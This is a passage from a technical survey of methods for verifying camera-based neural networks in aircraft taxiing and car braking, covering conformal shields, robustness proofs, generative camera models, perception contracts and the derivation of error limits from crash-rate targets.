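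The 381 runs took two hours and can estimate a probability only to within 10 percentage points. By the same formula, estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 3.8 million runs, or more than two years at that speed. A Markov chain can calculate such small risks almost instantly, but only for a simplified model of the aircraft. Other work replaces the confusion matrix. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses worst-case limits on the perception error, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a generative model of the camera.

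### Steering by a set of possible positions

A controller can also allow for perception errors while the aircraft is taxiing. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues tried this in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They trained a new convolutional network on part of a set of 5,500 simulated images and kept 825 (15%) for calibration.

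In the standard method, each calibration image gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave the true state. For a 95% guarantee with 825 images, the 785th smallest score is the threshold. For a new image, the set includes every state whose score is at most the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the network gives the centre strip a probability of 0.70, the right strip 0.22 and the left strip 0.08. The scores are 0.30, 0.78 and 0.92, so the set contains the centre and right strips.

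A "shield" then lets the controller take an action only if the risk of failure over the next few steps is low enough for every state in the set. If the set is large, there may be no such action, and the robot is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues evaluated the shield with a Markov model for up to 30 steps. The shield generally made failures less likely than one that used the network's single answer. With a 95% guarantee, the robot rarely got stuck and also completed its run more often. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs.

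The 95% is an average over images like those used for calibration, which came from random positions on the taxiway. Suppose the set contains the true state 97% of the time in most positions but only 60% of the time near the edge, and 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge. The average is still about 95%, but for a robot that has drifted to the edge, the set contains the true state only 60% of the time for as long as the robot stays there. Darkness absent from the calibration images could lower both figures. The team leaves proving that the complete system is safe to future work.

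In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address the problem of position by estimating error rates separately for each true state. These rates stay the same even if the controller visits some states more often than others. Their shield uses a confidence interval for each rate and carries over its estimate of the aircraft's state from one image to the next. In four simulated case studies, one of them based on TaxiNet, the method and its variants improved safety over existing shields, though the version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

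In one of their examples, the aircraft is in state 1 with a probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 that fits these figures is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it when the required probability is 50% but blocks it when the requirement is 60%.

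Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that a change in conditions can alter the error rates, and their intervals protect against this only if the new rates still lie within them. Errors that last for several images also cause problems for any method that combines evidence over time. If the network in the example gives the same output five times and the aircraft's state does not change, the lowest probability of state 1 rises from 54% after the first output to 92% after the fifth. But if one lasting patch of glare caused all five outputs, together they provide little more evidence than the first.

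## Proving bounds on networks and on the vehicles they steer

The Markov chains for TaxiNet turn error rates measured on a sample of images into the chance of an accident. Other researchers try to prove that a network makes no errors on any input within stated limits, so they don't need to estimate an error rate. They began with proofs about small changes to a single image and later extended them to vehicles that steer or brake by camera.

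### Local robustness and how to prove it

A classifier is locally robust around an image if no change within a stated limit alters the label it assigns. The limit, written ε, usually applies to each pixel value separately. If ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 256-level scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even this limit allows up to 3^3072 images, far too many to test.

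A verification tool calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest other score. If the margin stays above zero for every permitted image, the label cannot change.

Suppose a very small network has two inputs, x1 and x2. Both are 0.5, and each is free to move by 0.1. The margin is

0.3 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1),

where ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

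The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and each ReLU between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. A negative bound neither proves that the margin is positive nor reveals an error. The bound is too low because the calculation lets both ReLUs reach 0.2 at once, although x1 and x2 cannot each be larger than the other.

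Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1. The same bound holds when x2 is larger. These two cases cover every possibility, so the label cannot change.

Every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 of them could produce more than a billion. The best tools therefore tighten their bounds before they split. One way is to bound each ReLU from above with a straight line. If a stands for x1 − x2, then over the permitted range ReLU(a) is at most 0.5a + 0.1, and ReLU(−a) is at most −0.5a + 0.1. When the tool adds the two lines, a cancels out, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 0.2. This proves the margin of 0.1 without any splitting.

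A tool can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the example gives four boxes, and plain intervals are enough to prove a margin of 0.1 in each. For an image with 3,072 values, halving every range would give 2^3072 boxes, so this method suits only networks with a few inputs.

### What the 2026 competition shows

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), meaning that it either proved the property or found a counterexample. Its success varied with the kind of network:

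| Problem set | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, no images | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifiers trained to be provable | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The last two rows understate the tools' performance, because the organisers of those sets left out many easy problems or deliberately included hard ones. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN decided all but 5% of 60,000 problems on the networks in the last row.

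Developers trained those networks to make them easier to verify, which lowered their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct for 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to two brightness steps. For a network trained for changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The best DenseNet in Henriksson's experiments, which had ordinary training, classified 94.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

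The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove bounds on a network. The competition included the classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but some of its 18 problems involved changing only one pixel. The networks for generated images have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. By contrast, the networks in a set of transformer problems had to be shrunk to about 70,000 weights, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

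The competition also included a cut-down version of the YOLO object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A tool had to prove that at least one box would still report the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof shows that the detector does not miss the object, but it does not rule out false boxes elsewhere in the image.

The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 of these, most of them because of a bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

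When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed error only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample. A false proof could go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. One problem set contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, so that such false proofs can be caught. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others can check. A safety case that relies on a verification tool would need similar evidence that the tool is sound.

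### Why proofs around test images say little about outliers

A proof of local robustness covers a small region around one image that engineers already have. The competition's traffic-sign problems use three test images for each of three networks and allow changes of up to 15 brightness steps. In the first section's strip of pixels, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes some values by 80 steps, from 10 to 90. A photograph of the same sign from a slightly different position can therefore be far outside the proven region, and a photograph of the sign covered in snow can be even further outside.

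Raising the limit doesn't solve this. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compared a handwritten digit with a brightened copy, in which the most altered pixel differed by 17.16, and a copy with random noise, in which it differed by 16.02. A limit large enough to include the brightened digit would also include the noisy one, whose correct label is less clear. The network might then fail the test because of images that nobody expects it to recognise.

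They proposed proving robustness to particular transformations instead. Changing an image's brightness and contrast replaces every pixel value p with αp + β, so two numbers describe the whole family of images. The transformation becomes an extra layer in front of the network, and the tool searches over α and β. They did the same for shifts and changes of size, but tested the method only on a network for handwritten digits.

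Newer problems of this kind can still be very small in scale. One set in the 2026 competition covers indoor camera movements, with limits such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Transformations also need a starting image, and no shift or change of brightness turns a photograph of an upright bus into one of its underside. Local robustness means only that the label stays the same under small changes to the image. If a network confidently mislabels an overturned bus, a tool may well prove that the wrong label will persist under such changes.

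### A generated camera

A proof about a vehicle has to cover every image its camera could take from each position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that there is no established way to describe such a set of images mathematically. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the images.

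Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers trained their GAN on 10,000 pictures of a runway from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading as input, plus two "latent" numbers for whatever else can vary, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

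They then connected the generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes four numbers and outputs a steering command, so a tool can split the input space into small boxes, which would be impossible with the 128 pixels.

The proof divides positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool calculates the lowest and highest steering commands that any generated image could cause, then uses them to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this gives every cell the aircraft could ever reach. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The proof failed for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing away from the centreline, where the aircraft probably has too little time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading within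 10 degrees of the centreline reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.

This method allows for the worst generated image at every step, even the same bad image repeatedly, so unlike the Markov chains for TaxiNet, it does not assume that errors in successive images are independent. But it gives no probability, so a possible failure counts the same whether it is common or extremely rare.

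### The emergency-braking benchmark

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies the approach to a car driving toward a stopped vehicle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and must stop before it reaches the vehicle. Twenty times a second, a convolutional network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image. A second network uses this estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes. The generator produces each image from the distance and four latent numbers.

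The team divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. In simulation, the car crashed from 3,463 of them. Most of these crashes provide little evidence about perception, because the car could not have stopped in time from about 32% of the starting conditions even if it had braked at the benchmark's maximum of 7.93 m/s² from the first moment.

The method of following the car from cell to cell did not prove any cell safe, not even for a car that is almost stationary and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. The cause is rounding. Suppose the car is moving at 0.3 metres per second. The lightest braking slows it by 0.13 in one step, to 0.17. That speed is still in the lowest cell, and the method treats the whole cell as reachable, so the car may be moving at 0.3 again. In the analysis, it never stops and eventually creeps into the obstacle.

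Cai and colleagues reduced this error by "unrolling" the loop. They joined copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network that covers several steps. The analysis then rounds less often. Two steps were enough to prove 384 cells safe, and three steps were enough for 2,669. That left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, undecided, and longer chains took too much computing time.

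A car that updates its braking less often turned out to be easier to prove safe, although it drove slightly worse:

| Braking updates per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The number of undecided cells therefore depends more on the method than on the car. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett confirmed this by deciding all 10,000 cells of the original benchmark. Of the 3,868 previously undecided cells, 3,867 were safe and one was unsafe.

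Their procedure first simulates thousands of random starts in each cell and marks the cell unsafe if any of them ends in a crash. For the remaining cells, it calculates limits on the car's distance and speed at each step until the car is certain to have stopped. If the limits become too loose, the program splits the cell. It can also work backwards from the obstacle to show that the states reached so far cannot lead to a crash in the time left. This backward step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, while unrolling settled only three. The analysis took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors.

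The result is complete for the 10,000 cells, but for each distance it covers little more than a single image. Both teams let each of the four latent numbers vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. The published design describes these numbers as draws from a standard normal distribution. One such draw falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so together about four times in a billion.

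The model of the car is also idealised, with an exact speed reading and brakes that always respond the same way, so the proof would not hold on a wet road. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their proofs are safe from rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

The benchmark also has a colour version. Its original generator was too large for the team's graphics processor, so they trained a much smaller camera model on pictures from the driving simulator CARLA. The model has one latent number, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. They also replaced the network that estimates distance, which had attention layers like those in transformers, with a convolutional one.

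With these changes, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe, together 82% of the total. Nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed. This version covers a more meaningful range of conditions than the grey one, but it does not solve the colour benchmark as published.

Replacing the network made the proof easier at the expense of accuracy. The team gave three networks about ten hours of computing each:

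| Network that estimates the distance | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 98,000 weights | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Attention, 112,000 weights | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Attention, 1.73 million weights | 0.17 m | 10 |

A developer who chose the network that is easiest to verify would get one with more than twice the error of the largest.

### Perception contracts

A different approach is to start from the controller and determine how wrong the network can be. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) argue that it is hard to define a lane in pixels but easy to state that a car must stay in its lane. They therefore work back from that requirement to the network outputs that the controller can tolerate.

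A perception contract lists the permitted network outputs for each true state of the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines two conditions for it. "Correctness" means that the vehicle stays within its safe states as long as every output is permitted. "Conformance" means that the network gives only permitted outputs in the stated range of environments.

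Suppose a car is y metres to the right of the lane's centre and must stay within 1 metre of it. At each step, the controller moves the car to the left by half the offset that the network reports, r. The new offset is y − r/2, which stays between −1 and 1 as long as r is between 2y − 2 and 2y + 2. This range is the contract:

| True offset to the right | Permitted reports |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 m |
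| 0.5 m | −1 to 3 m |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 m |

At the right-hand limit, the network may overstate the offset by 3 metres but understate it by only 1 metre. The contract remains valid if engineers retrain the network, but they must check conformance again. If they change the controller, they need a new contract.

Hsieh and colleagues could prove correctness because it concerns ordinary code and equations. They tested conformance rather than trying to prove it, by running LaneNet, a convolutional network that finds lane markings, on simulated images and counting how often the contract permitted its output. The share could exceed 90% with narrower environments, finer contracts and a different safety condition, but the match was poor in some parts of the state space. When an output falls outside the contract, the proof no longer applies, but the vehicle does not necessarily crash.

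Miao and colleagues used the idea while the car was driving. Their software works out which true states could have produced each network output, and the controller then acts on the most dangerous one. They tested it in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the trips by an average of 2.8%. They attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance. They had learned the possible states from data, and the true state was not always among them.

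Engineers can prove conformance if they accept an image generator in place of the camera. The competition's generated-image problems are similar. In them, a tool must prove that the reported distance stays within a narrow range of the true distance for every image the generator can produce under stated limits. Across the 21 problems, α,β-CROWN found more violations than proofs.

### Images the camera model cannot draw

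Proofs with a generated camera cover only what the generator can depict, and this is the main objection to them. The braking benchmark involves one stopped vehicle on a road. If the generator never produces an overturned lorry or a person pushing a bicycle, the proof does not cover them, and these are the images on which classifiers are most likely to fail. Cai and colleagues accept that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that the method still goes beyond simulation and testing. That is true for the images it covers, where the proof rules out, for example, the slow drift that offline tests of steering networks did not detect.

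A poor generator can make a proof easier because it produces less varied images. Katz and colleagues trained one that only produced images of the runway between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image showing a dash. They noticed the problem by calculating the closest image the generator could produce to each training image, and chose another generator that could match the training images more closely.

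This check helps find gaps, but it compares the generator only with images that engineers have collected. Like TaxiNet's confusion matrix, it cannot reveal a condition missing from those images, such as fog. Similarity in pixels is also weak evidence that the network will treat two images alike, since very small changes to an image can change the label the network assigns.

Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their colour model reproduced new frames from the same simulator. Its root-mean-square error was about 30 brightness steps per value, compared with 49 for the original generator. Their model had an advantage because its training frames came from the same set of drives as the new frames. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either model to a real camera.

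Engineers could try to bridge the gap by also allowing every generated pixel to vary, which Katz and colleagues planned to explore. Allowing 30 steps of variation would be a severe demand. The classifiers trained to withstand just eight steps correctly classified only 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Giving a latent number a physical meaning is a more practical improvement. Engineers can compare the condition "The sun is between 0 and 90 degrees above the horizon" with the operational design domain and see that night is missing. They cannot do this with a range of −0.01 to 0.01 for an unnamed number. Tests are still needed to check whether the model draws a low sun correctly.

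For some objects, engineers can avoid learning the camera model. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) derive it from the camera's geometry and the known shape of a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. The model projects the corners of the shape onto the sensor and computes which pixels the shape covers. They use it to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angle, with a guaranteed limit on the error. They also test the network on pictures of a real traffic sign.

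The guarantee holds only if the object is fully visible, the image is black and white, and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a stated amount of pixel noise. Engineers can check these conditions more easily than they can check the coverage of a learned generator. The method suits standardised runway markings well, but a pedestrian has no fixed, flat outline, so Santa Cruz and colleagues offer no comparable solution for the braking car.

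A vehicle relying on any of these proofs on the road would also need an outlier detector to flag camera images unlike any the model can generate.

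## Deriving limits for the network from a safety target for the vehicle

The proofs and Markov chains in the last two sections start from a given network and calculate its effect on the vehicle. Developers also need to work in the other direction, from an acceptable crash rate to limits on the network's errors. The SMIRK team did not derive its 93% limit from such a rate.

### From a crash rate to missed frames

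Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a template for this derivation, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. They work at the University of Waterloo and at Denso, a maker of car parts. Their argument starts with a limit on the probability that the car, at a random moment, is in a crash caused by a perception error. Engineers break this limit down in four steps:

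1. They list the scenarios in which a perception error could cause a crash, give each a share of the limit, and keep a share for scenarios missing from the list.
2. For each scenario, they multiply three probabilities: that the scenario occurs, that a harmful sequence of errors occurs in it, and that such a sequence ends in a crash.
3. They split the second probability by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car drives, such as poor light.
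4. They calculate the probability of a harmful sequence from the error rate in single frames, which they can measure in a component-level test.

These steps follow from the rules of probability, so engineers need judgement and test results only at the lowest level. They must also show that no other sequence of perception errors could cause a crash in the scenario.

In the paper's example, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The network, PointPillars, detects objects in lidar data ten times a second, but the steps of the derivation would be the same for a camera. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². If it loses track of the stopped car at the worst moment and accelerates for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, it can no longer avoid a collision. The tracker drops a car only after the network has missed it in nine frames in a row, which come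 before these five, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames.

Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate on KITTI, a collection of street recordings from Karlsruhe. They defined a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the network missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
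| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.0011% | 0.0089% |

The two products add up to 0.01%, or one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres, so the limit is one crash every 5,000 kilometres from this scenario alone. No developer could accept that rate, but it is an upper limit, and most of it reflects a lack of data. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty, even though the network missed a smaller share of cars in those scenes. If the team had tested as many crowded frames as uncrowded ones and found the same 4.5% miss rate, the limit would have been almost nine times lower.

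The same steps turn a safety target into a limit for the network. Suppose a developer accepts one such crash per 10 million kilometres, which is 20 million approaches. The chance of 14 misses in 55 frames must then be at most 0.000005%, so the network can miss the car in at most about 4.2% of frames.

### Premises that are hard to support

The 4.2% limit is lenient for such a demanding target because it treats misses as independent, which makes 14 of them in one approach extremely unlikely. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is wrong for unusual cars, which the network may miss in every frame. If it misses one stopped car in 1,000 this way, at least 0.1% of approaches contain a harmful sequence. That is ten times the limit they calculated and 20,000 times the developer's target, yet the average miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. A developer could give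 unusual cars their own category in step 3, but would first have to identify them.

The share for unlisted scenarios, which the example leaves blank, is also hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a network may fail in situations that people handle easily, such as an overturned lorry on a clear day. Such situations would be rare in the crash records.

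The 14-frame threshold depends on the rest of the vehicle. The nine frames of memory help only if the tracker has already registered the stopped car. If the network has missed it from the start, far fewer than 14 further misses are enough for a crash. The example also assumes that the network never misjudges the position or speed of a car it has detected, and that all other components work as designed. On the other hand, the result is too high because Salay and colleagues count every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered and the tracker would not lose the car.

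When engineers retrain the network, they only have to measure its miss rates again and can keep most of the argument.

### Weighting failures by how often they matter

The Waterloo template works with a few named scenarios. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead divide the network's whole input space into small cells. They want to know the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input. To get it, they multiply how often inputs fall in each cell by how often the network fails there, and add up the products. A small invented example has three cells:

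| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0048 |

The rare cell supplies 62.5% of the failures with 1% of the use.

Dong and colleagues set a limit for this total using a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to a hazard. Suppose an underwater vehicle gets too close to a pipeline only if the network mislabels the pipeline and a separate sonar check also fails. If the sonar check fails with a probability of 0.01, the two failures are independent, and the acceptable probability of the hazard is 0.00001, the network may fail with a probability of at most 0.001.

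Estimating the total requires several assumptions. Dong and colleagues make each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that a cell should contain only one correct label. They estimate each cell's share of use from the density of the collected data, which they assume represents real operation. They then test random points in each cell. If a cell contains no labelled data, they treat the label the network gives most often as correct.

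This last rule is risky because a network that mislabels almost everything in a cell would get a nearly perfect score there. Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. With ten classes this is not enough, because a network that is right 15% of the time beats guessing, and its most frequent label could still be wrong. Dong and colleagues accept that regions of very poor performance would need another solution, such as labelling by people.

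### Points, pictures and robots

The team first tested the method on points in a square, which the network had to sort into classes.

| Data set | Error on test points | Average failure rate of all cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the failure rate because the network makes most of its errors in the middle of the square, where most of the points lie.

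The gap between the first and last columns is harder to explain. If the test points represent real use, as the method assumes, the test error estimates the same probability as the weighted rate. For the sparse data, however, the test error is almost ten times the weighted rate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low rates to the networks' robustness, but using the network's own prediction as the correct label in empty cells could also have masked errors.

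The published confidence limits also appear too narrow. For the main example, the table gives an upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations, but the limit in the table seems to use 1.96 times the variance instead. With the printed variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many cells to test them all, so the team compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the shares of use from those numbers, and tested the surroundings of randomly chosen images from the data set. This method avoids the problem of labelling empty cells by leaving them out, so an overturned bus that appears in no collected image adds nothing to the total.

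The team also applied the method to two vehicles. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. The same training cut its score from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable.

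Neither case study compares its estimate with a numerical safety target. For the underwater vehicle, the team proposes matching the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but notes that the data may not exist. The method also covers only classification; position, timing and tracking are left to future work.

### How many tests a target needs

A developer could skip these models and simply test until the target is proven. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

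n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Target for the failure probability | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 20 million | about 60 million |

The last row is the stopped-car target. With an approach every 500 metres, 60 million approaches take 30 million kilometres of driving, and a single crash would raise the requirement to about 47 million kilometres. The Waterloo template instead requires showing that the network misses fewer than 4.2% of frames. If the measured rate were 3%, about 1,350 frames would be enough. The template needs so much less data because it assumes that misses are independent.

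The 3/p rule also shows a flaw in the template's formula for confidence limits, which adds a margin that shrinks to zero as the measured miss rate does. If the network had detected the car in all 67 crowded frames, the formula would have given an upper limit of 0%. By the 3/p rule, 67 successes support an upper limit no lower than about 4.5%, and at a lower confidence level.

Rare inputs account for most of the uncertainty because tests seldom include them. If engineers draw 1,000 test images for the three-cell example in proportion to use, only ten come from the rare cell, but those ten account for 54% of the variance of the estimated total failure rate. Engineers can test that cell more heavily and weight the results accordingly, but this does not help if they are unsure how often the cell occurs. If its true share of use is anywhere between 0.5% and 2%, and the common cell makes up the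 difference, the total failure rate is between 0.0033 and 0.0078. Only more data on actual operation would narrow this range.

### Stop signs under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, requires developers to trace each safety requirement for an AI system to its source and to justify the refinement. It also requires them to report to the vehicle's developers any part of the input space where the system does not meet its requirements. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for the British Standards Institution in which a camera network has to detect stop signs.

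Engineers start with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They divide it by the number of signs the car will encounter over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing one. They combine this probability with the number of frames the car needs to recognise a sign and the distance at which it has to start braking to derive requirements for the network. They then turn these requirements into a score for training and testing.

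| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Network, missed signs | Correct detection in 95% of frames with a sign within 80 m |
| Network, position | Within 1.2 m of the true position |
| Test score | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |

The example gives no number for the first row, so readers can't check whether 95% follows from it. Even with a number, deriving 95% would require an assumption about how the misses are distributed across signs. If a car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, a network that is right in 95% of frames could miss ten signs completely, or it could miss each sign in a few frames but still detect all 200.

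The last step has a similar gap. A network that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms and never finds the other 10% has an average precision of 0.90. It would reach the required test score but fail the 95% requirement. Hawkins says developers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the higher-level requirements. Average precision alone cannot show this, because very different combinations of missed signs and false alarms can give the same score.

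The score must also hold in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for damaged or partly hidden signs. In the example, the chosen network keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 in artificially altered images. To apply this result to real roads, engineers would have to show what fog density that level represents.

### Performance in fog and other situations

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also weight performance by use, but their cells are situations that engineers can name, such as a rainy night. Their method is meant for data collected while the vehicle is in service, for example in "shadow mode", where the network processes real images but does not influence the driving. Each success or failure updates the estimate for the situation where it occurred. If a failure occurs when the system is 80% sure that it is raining, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count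 and 0.2 to the dry one.

The team tested the method on a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 street images from the BDD100K collection, counting each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

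The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for each situation, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24. This hardly changes estimates from large samples but prevents extreme conclusions from very small ones. For example, the only truck in the images from foggy nights went undetected, but the method gives a detection rate of 33% with very high uncertainty, instead of 0%.

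People in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total, so the overall rate would barely change if the detector found none of them. The overall rate is therefore of little use to someone driving through fog for an hour, just as TaxiNet's pooled risk was of little use for taxiing in the dark. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy result mainly as a reason to test more or to restrict the vehicle's use. If the 22 trials were independent, the result would already be fairly strong evidence of poor performance, since 5 successes would be compatible with true rates of only about 8% to 45%. But they may not be independent, because the 22 people may come from just a few images.

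None of these rates measures safety, because they don't account for how far away people are or the order in which the misses occur. The method also depends on recognising the situation correctly. When the team deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for foggy dawns rose towards the clear-day rate.

### A simpler safety layer behind the network

Developers can also relax the requirements on the network by adding a simpler system that they can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar algorithm runs alongside the network and detects obstacles without classifying them. If the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm has detected, the safety layer stops the car.

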